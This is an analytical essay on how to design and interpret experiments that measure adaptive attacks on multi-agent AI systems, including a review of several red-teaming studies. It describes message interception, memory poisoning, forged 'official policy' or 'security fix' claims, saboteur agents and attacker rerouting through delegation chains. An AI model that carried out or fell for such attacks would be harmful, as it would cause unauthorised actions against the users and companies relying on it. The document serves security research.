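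Evidence from clinical trials suggests that hiding the arm from assessors matters most when outcomes are subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, found that assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated its effect on subjective outcomes. The influence was negligible in an analysis that combined objective and subjective outcomes. Hiding the arm can't remove errors caused by the content of a run, such as its length, so a harm that the experimenter can check against a list is still preferable.

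### An invented data set from start to finish

Suppose the experimenter runs the plan with the original definition of harm, an unauthorised payment. These are the results for the main layout and budget, with 450 runs per arm:

| Arm | Runs with harm | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1.1% | 0.5% to 2.6% |
| Random faults | 32 | 7.1% | 5.1% to 9.9% |
| Best fixed strategy | 126 | 28.0% | 24.1% to 32.3% |
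| History-free attacker | 135 | 30.0% | 25.9% to 34.4% |
| Adaptive attacker | 176 | 39.1% | 34.7% to 43.7% |

A 95% interval comes from a procedure that contains the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The intervals for single arms are not the best way to compare two arms, because they ignore the fact that both arms used the same batches. The main comparison needs the outcomes batch by batch:

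| | Adaptive attacker: harm | Adaptive attacker: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| History-free attacker: harm | 85 | 50 |
| History-free attacker: no harm | 91 | 224 |

Only the batches with different outcomes in the two arms provide evidence of a difference. The adaptive attacker alone caused harm in 91 of these, and the history-free attacker alone in 50. The estimated adaptation effect is (91 − 50)/450, or 9.1 points, and its standard error is

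√[(91 + 50) − (91 − 50)²/450] / 450 = 2.6 points

The 95% interval is 9.1 ± 1.96 × 2.6, or 4.0 to 14.2 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 2.9 to 15.3 points.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for paired outcomes. For a split of 91 to 50, the test statistic is (|91 − 50| − 1)² / (91 + 50), or 11.3. If feedback made no difference, a value at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 experiments.

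The same method gives an interval for every step from clean runs to the adaptive attacker:

| Step | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean to random faults | 6.0 points | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| Random faults to fixed strategy | 20.9 points | 16.4 to 25.4 |
| Fixed strategy to history-free attacker | 2.0 points | −2.7 to 6.7 |
| History-free to adaptive attacker | 9.1 points | 4.0 to 14.2 |

More than half of the 38-point rise comes from choosing alterations with a goal in mind. Feedback accounts for about a quarter, with an interval from about a tenth to more than a third.

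The results also differ by model:

| Model running the agents | History-free attacker | Adaptive attacker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 22% | 6 points |
| B | 30% | 43% | 13 points |
| C | 44% | 52% | 8 points |

With 150 batches per model, each difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance could easily explain why feedback appears most useful against model B.

The table also shows why the arms must use the same mix of models. Suppose the adaptive attacker had faced model C in 300 runs, B in 100 and A in 50. Even with no benefit from feedback, its overall rate of harm would have been 37.8%, compared with 30% for the history-free attacker. A stratified test prevents this error by comparing the arms within each model before combining the results. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is standard for yes-or-no outcomes, and McNemar's test is the special case where every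 matched pair is its own stratum.

The main comparison was fixed in advance, so the experimenter tests it at the full 5% level. The other comparisons need a correction for multiple testing, such as Holm's method, which uses their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Holm's method orders the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. With p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the first passes because it is below 0.0167. The second fails because it is above 0.025, so the third also fails, although both would have passed if tested alone. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) computes paired and clustered intervals and corrections for multiple tests.

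Crashed runs are common in tests of AI agents, and the way they are counted can change the estimated adaptation effect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of agent configuration and task finished in some runs and not in others. Suppose that 40 runs in the adaptive arm and ten in the history-free arm crashed before any unauthorised payment. The plan counts them as harmless because no money left the company. Dropping them would raise the two rates to 42.9% and 30.7%, and the adaptation effect from 9.1 points to 12.2. The attacker may have caused the extra crashes, so dropping them would raise its measured success rate for breaking the system without achieving its goal. The experimenter should report crashes separately as a second kind of harm, and may repeat a run only if it failed before the attack began.

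### What each pattern of results permits

In the next table, "=" means that the experiment showed that two rates are close enough to treat as equal, which is a stronger claim than failing to find a difference. The conclusions apply only to the attackers, budget and system in the experiment.

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Adaptive = history-free = fixed = random > clean | The number of faults explains the harm, and choosing them carefully added nothing |
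| Adaptive = history-free = fixed > random | Planning matters, but feedback added nothing |
| Adaptive > history-free = fixed > random | Both planning and feedback add harm |
| Adaptive = fixed > history-free | This attacker relies on feedback, but a prepared attack does as much harm without it |
| Adaptive = history-free > fixed | Feedback doesn't explain the advantage, which may come from writing for the current message or from a weak fixed strategy |
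| History-free > adaptive | Feedback misled the attacker, or the attacker gave up after refusals |
| All arms = clean | The system resisted these attacks, or the attacks never worked properly |

In the fourth pattern, a study without a fixed-strategy arm would report a large adaptation effect, and the company might respond by hiding the checker's refusals from outsiders. That would help little, because an attacker could prepare equally harmful alterations in advance.

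The invented data come close to the third pattern but don't establish it. The history-free attacker caused 2.0 points more harm than the fixed strategy. The interval for this difference includes zero, but it also includes 6 points, so the experiment has not shown that the two cause equal harm.

### When the experiment finds nothing

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence that an effect is absent. To show that any effect is too small to matter, the experimenter has to decide in advance on an equivalence margin, the size below which an effect is unimportant. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, for example, doctors treat a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale as the smallest that matters in lower back pain, because patients then say they feel slightly better. The company might decide that an adaptation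 effect of less than 5 points in either direction would not change its defences.

Two tests then check whether the data rule out an effect above +5 points and an effect below −5. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The 90% interval for the difference between the fixed strategy and the history-free attacker runs from −1.9 to 5.9 points, so the data do not show equivalence. Showing equivalence takes many runs. If both true rates were 30%, an experiment without pairing would need about 1,440 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

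Even a narrow interval around zero may reflect a poor test of adaptation. The attacking model may refuse to write forged instructions, and those runs then resemble clean ones. If it refuses in 40% of runs, a true effect of 15 points in the remaining runs becomes 9 points overall. The experimenter should count refusals in every arm, because an attacker that reads about its earlier attempts may refuse more often than one that doesn't.

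A small budget can also hide the effect, because the attacker can learn little from two or three alterations. But if the history-free attacker already causes harm in 96% of runs, feedback can add at most 4 percentage points. A lower budget or a harder task would leave more room for a difference.

Kaplan's experiment shows that testing only one setting can hide a real change. With step-by-step reasoning on, which was the default, training data in which three quarters of the answers were harmful had no detectable effect on self-interest. With reasoning off, the same trained model was 30 points less likely to give the acceptable answer than one trained only on correct advice.

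A positive control is a test in which the experimenter knows an effect exists, so failing to find it reveals a fault in the method. A positive control for adaptation can be a copy of the payment system with a planted weakness that only feedback can reveal. At the start of each run, the modified checker picks a secret number from 1 to 100. It releases any payment that has this number attached. Otherwise, it refuses the payment and reports whether the attached number was too high or too low. Both attackers know these rules but not the secret number.

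As in the network example, an attacker that uses the replies can find the number within seven attempts. With 20 attempts, a fixed list of different numbers succeeds in 20% of runs, and a history-free attacker that guesses at random succeeds in about 18%, because it may repeat guesses. The adaptive attacker should therefore beat both by about 80 percentage points. If it doesn't, the replies may not be reaching it, or it may be unable to use them, and a null result on the real system then means little. The checker must pick a new number for every run, because otherwise a fixed strategy could include the number once someone had found it.

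Success on this control shows only that the attacker can use very clear feedback. A real checker might refuse a payment without giving a reason, and its replies might vary from run to run. The experimenter can make the control harder by having the checker give the hint after only some refusals, or sometimes give the wrong hint. The point at which the adaptive attacker loses its lead shows how informative the replies must be for this attacker to benefit.

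## What have attacks on multi-agent systems shown so far?

None of the seven main attack studies on multi-agent systems reports all five arms of the payment experiment, and most report only one or two. Several are still informative because they change one thing, such as an agent's position or the wording of a message, while the number of faults stays the same. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that benchmarks largely neglect messages between agents and the field lacks a comparable measure beyond the attack success rate.

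### Careless agents and saboteurs

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, come closest to setting random faults beside deliberate sabotage. They put one faulty agent into each of six systems that write code, solve maths problems, translate or judge texts. One method, AutoInject, intercepts the agent's messages and has a language model insert errors at a set rate, by default into a fifth of the lines of every message. The other, AutoTransform, rewrites the agent's instructions before the run so that it makes mistakes its colleagues are unlikely to notice. A clean arm has neither. The table shows how far the average score fell from the clean arm, on a scale of 0 to 100:

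| Model running the agents | Inserted errors | Agent told to make errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 11.3 | 18.2 |

Intent added nothing on GPT-3.5. It seems to have added 7 points on GPT-4o, but the arms also differed in the number of errors and the skill behind them. AutoInject always delivers its errors, while the saboteurs sometimes produced none, and those running on GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of their task and make corrections when other agents asked. The skill differed because GPT-3.5 wrote AutoInject's errors even when GPT-4o ran all the agents, including the saboteur. Ju and colleagues later made a closer comparison in their consensus experiments, where the single insider either took random positions or was trained to persuade.

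The comparison between team layouts is more reliable. Scores fell by about 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones, and this order held for both models and both kinds of fault. The sizes of the drops are less certain than their order, because the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical systems (12.1% and 9.2%). The paper also tested only two systems per layout, and these differ in other ways.

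Huang and colleagues also found that more errors don't always do more harm. When they raised the share of wrong lines in an altered message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because the errors became obvious enough for another agent to demand a correction. In some settings, systems even scored higher with inserted errors than without them, since an agent that spotted the new error sometimes got an older one fixed too. Harm can therefore fall at first as the number of faults rises.

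Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, offer another apparent comparison of incoherent and strategic agents. Their attacker knows each agent's role and tools, and can alter the user's request, the data that tools return or the instructions of some agents, but settles all of this before the run. The benchmark has 300 attack cases, 50 for each of six attack types, which Kavathekar and colleagues ran on ten models. In one layout with a central coordinator, a "Byzantine" agent succeeded in 43.6% of cases on average, and colluding agents in 4.2%. (Here "Byzantine" means only that the agent gives inconsistent or nonsensical output.)

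Collusion often failed because only one of the partners completed its part, a problem a lone agent doesn't have. The two attack types also use different cases and corrupt different numbers of agents. The results therefore don't show that nonsense is ten times as dangerous as collusion. The benchmark's 100 harmless tasks can't serve as a clean arm for the attacks, because they are different tasks and measure whether the system can do its job, not how often the harmful action would happen without an attack. The benchmark does show that attacks written in advance often work on these models. False claims of authority, for example, succeeded 82% of the time in one layout.

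### One error, different positions and wordings

*From Spark to Fire* treats the spread of a false claim like an infection. Let β be the probability that an agent relying on the claim passes it to a connected agent in the next round, and δ the probability that an agent drops it. Let ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, measure how densely the agents are connected. In a group of n agents who all hear each other it equals n − 1. A small error then grows at first if

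βρ(A) > δ

With five such agents, a 10% chance of passing the claim on and a 20% chance of dropping it, the left side is 0.4 and the error spreads. In the fitted models δ was at most 0.025, so agents almost never dropped a claim once they had adopted it. The condition does not depend on how the error arose, and an attacker can affect the spread only by choosing where the claim enters and how convincing it sounds.

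The paper distinguishes errors that arise inside a system from attacks, but the experimenters planted both. To imitate an internal error, they put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's system-level instructions. In five of six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it. In the attack experiment, they sent a false claim as an ordinary message at the start of the run, and without embellishment it rarely corrupted the final result. These results don't establish that accidents spread better than attacks, because agents are built to obey system-level instructions and the two experiments used different claims and different measures. Neither experiment measured how often internal errors arise naturally.

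Comparisons within each experiment are much more useful. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, the experimenters planted the same kind of error either in the central agent or in a worker. Infection reached 100% in both frameworks when the error started in the central agent, but only 15.9% and 9.7% when it started in a worker. The experimenters planted one error each time, so the number of faults can't explain the gap.

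Wording mattered just as much. The attacker sent the false claim plain, dressed up as official policy, or presented as an urgent security fix. These are the shares of corrupted final results on multi-step logic problems:

| Framework | Plain claim | Official policy | Security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 0.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| MetaGPT | 46.7% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| CrewAI | 3.3% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
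| LangGraph | 11.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Each attack is a single message fixed before the run, and the paper excludes attackers that react to intermediate states. The differences it reports are therefore between fixed strategies, and they are as large as most of the advantages that other studies report for adaptive attackers.

A third study, *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It presents an agent-in-the-middle (AiTM) attack, in which the attacker reads the messages sent to one victim agent and feeds that agent instructions of its own. The attacker knows the task but not the system's layout or models, and it controls no agent. In a three-agent debate over biology questions, the attacker tried to make the group give a specified wrong answer. It succeeded 43.9% of the time when the victim spoke second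 and 95.3% when the victim spoke last. When the victim spoke second, making the attacker's prompt more persuasive raised the success rate from 13.6% to 30.3% and then to 43.9%.

### Choosing which agents to corrupt

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MASTRIKE*, let the attacker calculate which agents are worth corrupting. The attacker knows the agents' roles and connections and sees the messages between them. It may corrupt two agents, but not the one that holds the tool needed for the harmful action. To choose, it estimates each agent's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what one member adds to a group. If v(C) is the attack success rate when the attacker controls the group C, the value of agent i among n agents is

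φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum covers every group C that leaves out agent i. This is the average rise in success when agent i joins, taken over all the orders in which agents could join.

Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time if it corrupts only agent A, never if it corrupts only agent B, and 50% of the time if it corrupts both. A adds 10 points if it is corrupted first and 50 if it is corrupted second, so its value is the average, 30. B adds 0 or 40, so its value is 20. The pair also has an interaction score of 40, because its success rate is 40 points higher than the sum of the two separate rates. The attacker picks the pair with the highest total of values and interaction score, then writes coordinated instructions for both agents and revises them after each failure.

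Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated finance, software and customer-relations teams, against four earlier attacks that could also corrupt two agents:

| Model running the agents | Best earlier attack | MASTRIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 51.0% |

The attacks corrupted the same number of agents, so that number doesn't explain these gaps. However, estimating the Shapley values took as many as 5,120 runs per domain (64 groups of agents on 80 tasks) before the attack began, and the earlier attacks had no such preparation. They also lacked the coordinated writing, so the table can't show how much the choice of agents contributed.

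The main comparison has no arm that gives the same writing and revisions to a random pair of agents, which would show the effect of choosing the pair. Xu and colleagues already have some of the data for a rougher version of this test. In the finance team, the attacker could corrupt any of six agents, and the estimation covered every possible group of them, including all 15 pairs. The average success rate of those pairs is exactly what a random choice of pair would achieve with the scripted outputs used at that stage. The estimation also covered the empty group, which is a clean arm.

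Low success rates in this study also need careful interpretation, since a system may resist an attack simply because it can't do the job properly. In customer relations, the attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 2.5% to 32.5% of cases, depending on the type of harm, but that system also completed none of the harmless tasks involving deals or communication.

### Attackers that watch and revise

AiTM is designed to adapt, with the attacking model reviewing its previous instruction and the messages it has since intercepted before it writes the next one. In the three-agent chain, it has no previous instruction to review, because each agent passes its work on only once. The attacker intercepts one message and writes one instruction, which it can fit to that message. Attempts to induce a specified behaviour still succeeded 77.4% to 98.5% of the time in the chain, compared with 43.9% to 96.3% in the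 debate, where the attacker could revise. Very high success rates therefore don't require feedback from earlier attempts. The lower rates in the debate don't show that feedback is useless, because a debate also gives honest agents a chance to object.

Feedback wasn't enough for AiTM in Xu and colleagues' tests either. They refined both AiTM and their own attack against Claude Opus 4.7, but AiTM never succeeded. The models, tasks and definition of success all differed from the original study's, so a success rate of 40% or 98% applies only to the particular system attacked.

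In *MASTRIKE*, Xu and colleagues refined their attacks only against Claude Opus 4.7, then used the finished versions unchanged against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time against Claude and, as a fixed strategy, 55.6% and 51.0% of the time against the other two models. The attacker therefore needed feedback from some system to prepare, but not from the one it finally attacked. In Jain and colleagues' single-agent replays, by contrast, attacks mostly failed on a different model. We can't read the drop in *MASTRIKE*'s success rates as an adaptation effect, because the three models may differ in how vulnerable they are. Refining the attack separately against each model, and comparing it with the transferred version on the same model, would measure how much the target's own feedback adds.

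*ATLAS*, an attack algorithm published in 2026, competes with other adaptive attackers. It first probes a system's defences, then chooses among eight ways of routing an attack through the agents. If an agent agrees to a harmful request but doesn't carry it out, the algorithm tries again through a different chain of delegation. Success requires evidence that a tool actually ran, which is a stricter test than an agent's word. The trial covered 25 objectives in four business settings, with four target models:

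| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per objective |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 85.9% | 5.7 |
| GOAT | 82.5% | 10.7 |
| TAP | 75.3% | 9.3 |
| Crescendo | 63.1% | 10.7 |

All three rival methods also revise their attacks in response to the target, so the comparison shows which adaptive method works best but not how much adapting contributes. The lead over GOAT is 3.4 points. The reduction in queries is more impressive, but the average number used depends on when each method stops, and the abstract doesn't give each method's query limit. The choice of target mattered more than the choice of attack. In a comparison of ten models, the success rate was 62.9% against GPT-4.1 and 38.6% against GPT-4o-mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of attacks.

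### A false memory and its controls

The study with the most careful controls has no adaptive attacker. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) examines teams of agents that store records of solved tasks and consult them later. One of three agents is malicious. It sees what any member sees and can't edit the stored records directly. In up to three early tasks, it helps the team reach the right answer but adds a false statement relevant to a later question. The system stores the record as a success and may retrieve it when that question arrives. The malicious agent then urges the other agents to apply it.

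Ahn and Chang separated these elements with two further arms. In one, the attacker makes the same false claim during the later question, with no poisoned record. In the other, the record is there but an honest agent has replaced the attacker. The table gives the share of questions on which the team switched from the right answer to the attacker's chosen one, counting only questions it had answered correctly in a clean run:

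| Arm | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned record and attacker | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Poisoned record, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Same claim, no poisoned record | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |

The first and last rows show that a claim does far more damage through memory than through direct argument. The same pattern appeared on a second model, where direct argument never exceeded 7.6%. Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to credibility, because agents trust a statement that comes from a past success. That is plausible, but the arms also differ in timing. Agents see a retrieved record before they answer at all, but they see a direct claim only in the second of two debate rounds, after they have given a first answer. Showing agents the same text before the first round, without describing it as a past success, would separate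 the effect of credibility from that of timing.

The gap between the first two rows partly reflects the attacker's vote. The team decides by majority, so when the attacker votes for the wrong answer, only one honest agent has to switch for the team to get the answer wrong. When an honest agent takes the attacker's place, two have to switch. If agents switched independently, the switching rate that yields 60.2% without the attacker would yield about 81% with its vote, even if it persuaded nobody. Agents running on the same model tend to switch together, which reduces the effect of the extra vote, so the vote's contribution lies somewhere between nothing and the whole gap. On the second model, Ahn and Chang could measure the honest agents' confidence in the wrong answer. It was 0.59 without the attacker and 0.86 with it, so persuasion did play a part there.

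The questions about misconceptions also offer only two answers, so any mistake on them matches the attacker's chosen answer, even one the team would have made anyway. Each condition ran once, so nobody knows how many of these questions the team would have got wrong in a second clean run. Ordinary variation may account for part of the 18.1%, but not for 79.5%.

Ahn and Chang also compare their attack with two earlier ones, which reached at most 18.1% in the same memory system. The budgets were unequal, because the memory attacker acts in up to four tasks and the others in one. A random arm exists only on paper. If the attacker picked three of the ten early tasks at random, the chance of including at least one of the three most similar to the later question would be

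1 − C(7,3)/C(10,3) = 1 − 35/120 = 70.8%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Choosing by similarity raised this to 96.0%. If a record's influence doesn't depend on how the attacker chose it, random planting would cut success on the misconceptions from about 80% to about 60%. Most of the harm would then come from having a false record in memory at all, and relatively little from placing it cleverly.

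### Which arms each study reports

The figures in this table are based on different definitions of success, so they can be compared only within a row, if at all. "Partly" marks an arm that resembles the one in the column heading but lacks at least one of its features.

| Study | Clean | Random | Fixed | History-free | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Same tasks, no faults | Partly: errors at set rates in one chosen agent, 11–12 points lost | Agent told beforehand to err, 11–18 points lost | Not reported | Not reported |
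| He and colleagues (AiTM) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 40.7–99.3% |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | Partly: separate harmless tasks | Partly: incoherent agent, 44% in one layout | 4–82% by attack type in the same layout | Not reported | Not reported |
| *ATLAS* | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | 85.9%; rivals 63.1–82.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Not in main comparison | Not in main comparison | Earlier prompts 0–19.4%; own attack transferred unchanged 51.0% and 55.6% | Not reported | 61.8% |
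| *From Spark to Fire* | Not reported | Not reported | Plain claim 0–46.7%; dressed-up claim 31.7–100% | Not reported | Out of scope |
| Ahn and Chang | 67–83% of answers correct | Calculated for the choice of tasks, not run | 32.5–79.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

The history-free column is empty because none of these studies withheld the target's earlier responses from the attacker. The direct-claim arm in the memory study comes closest, but it removes a poisoned record and leaves the attacker's knowledge of those responses intact.

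### What a proof of vulnerability needs

Many of the empty cells are reasonable omissions, because a study that sets out only to prove that a vulnerability exists doesn't need random, fixed or history-free arms. One successful attack is enough, whether the attacker learned it or found it by chance, as with Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences. Even a clean arm is unnecessary when the outcome is too unusual to happen by accident. In some AiTM tests, for example, an attack succeeded if the finished program contained a function that nobody had requested and that scanned the user's files. Extra arms also cost money, and a developer who has to fix a vulnerability may reasonably prefer to spend that money on finding the next one.

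This defence covers the finding that the attack works, but not explanations of why it works or claims that one method beats another. All seven studies claim at least slightly more than that the attack works. He and colleagues go the least beyond that finding, and say they "simply present results" because they lack a benchmark to compare with. But they credit the attacker's review of its earlier instructions with making it more effective, although their main results include no attacker without that review. *ATLAS* claims a 47% smaller attack budget than rival methods, a comparison that requires the same query limits and stopping rules for each method.

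Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems have "emergent risks unique to collaborative settings". To support that, they would need to run the same attacks on a single agent, especially since two of the most successful types, injected instructions and false authority, need only one agent to work. Huang and colleagues include a comparison without faulty agents, so they can show that faulty agents lower scores. Their explanation for why hierarchical teams cope better is that a leader compares several answers, but no experiment tests this by adding or removing only the leader.

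Xu and colleagues call it "critical" to model both the importance of individual agents and their interactions, but only a comparison with other choices of agents could establish this. Ahn and Chang's credibility explanation is better supported than most, but the effect of credibility still has to be separated from that of timing. *From Spark to Fire* makes the boldest claim, that the spread of errors is a structural consequence of the network and "not a quirk of a particular prompt". Its own results count against this. In LangGraph, a change of wording raised the share of corrupted results on the same logic problems from 11.7% to 100%, with the network unchanged.
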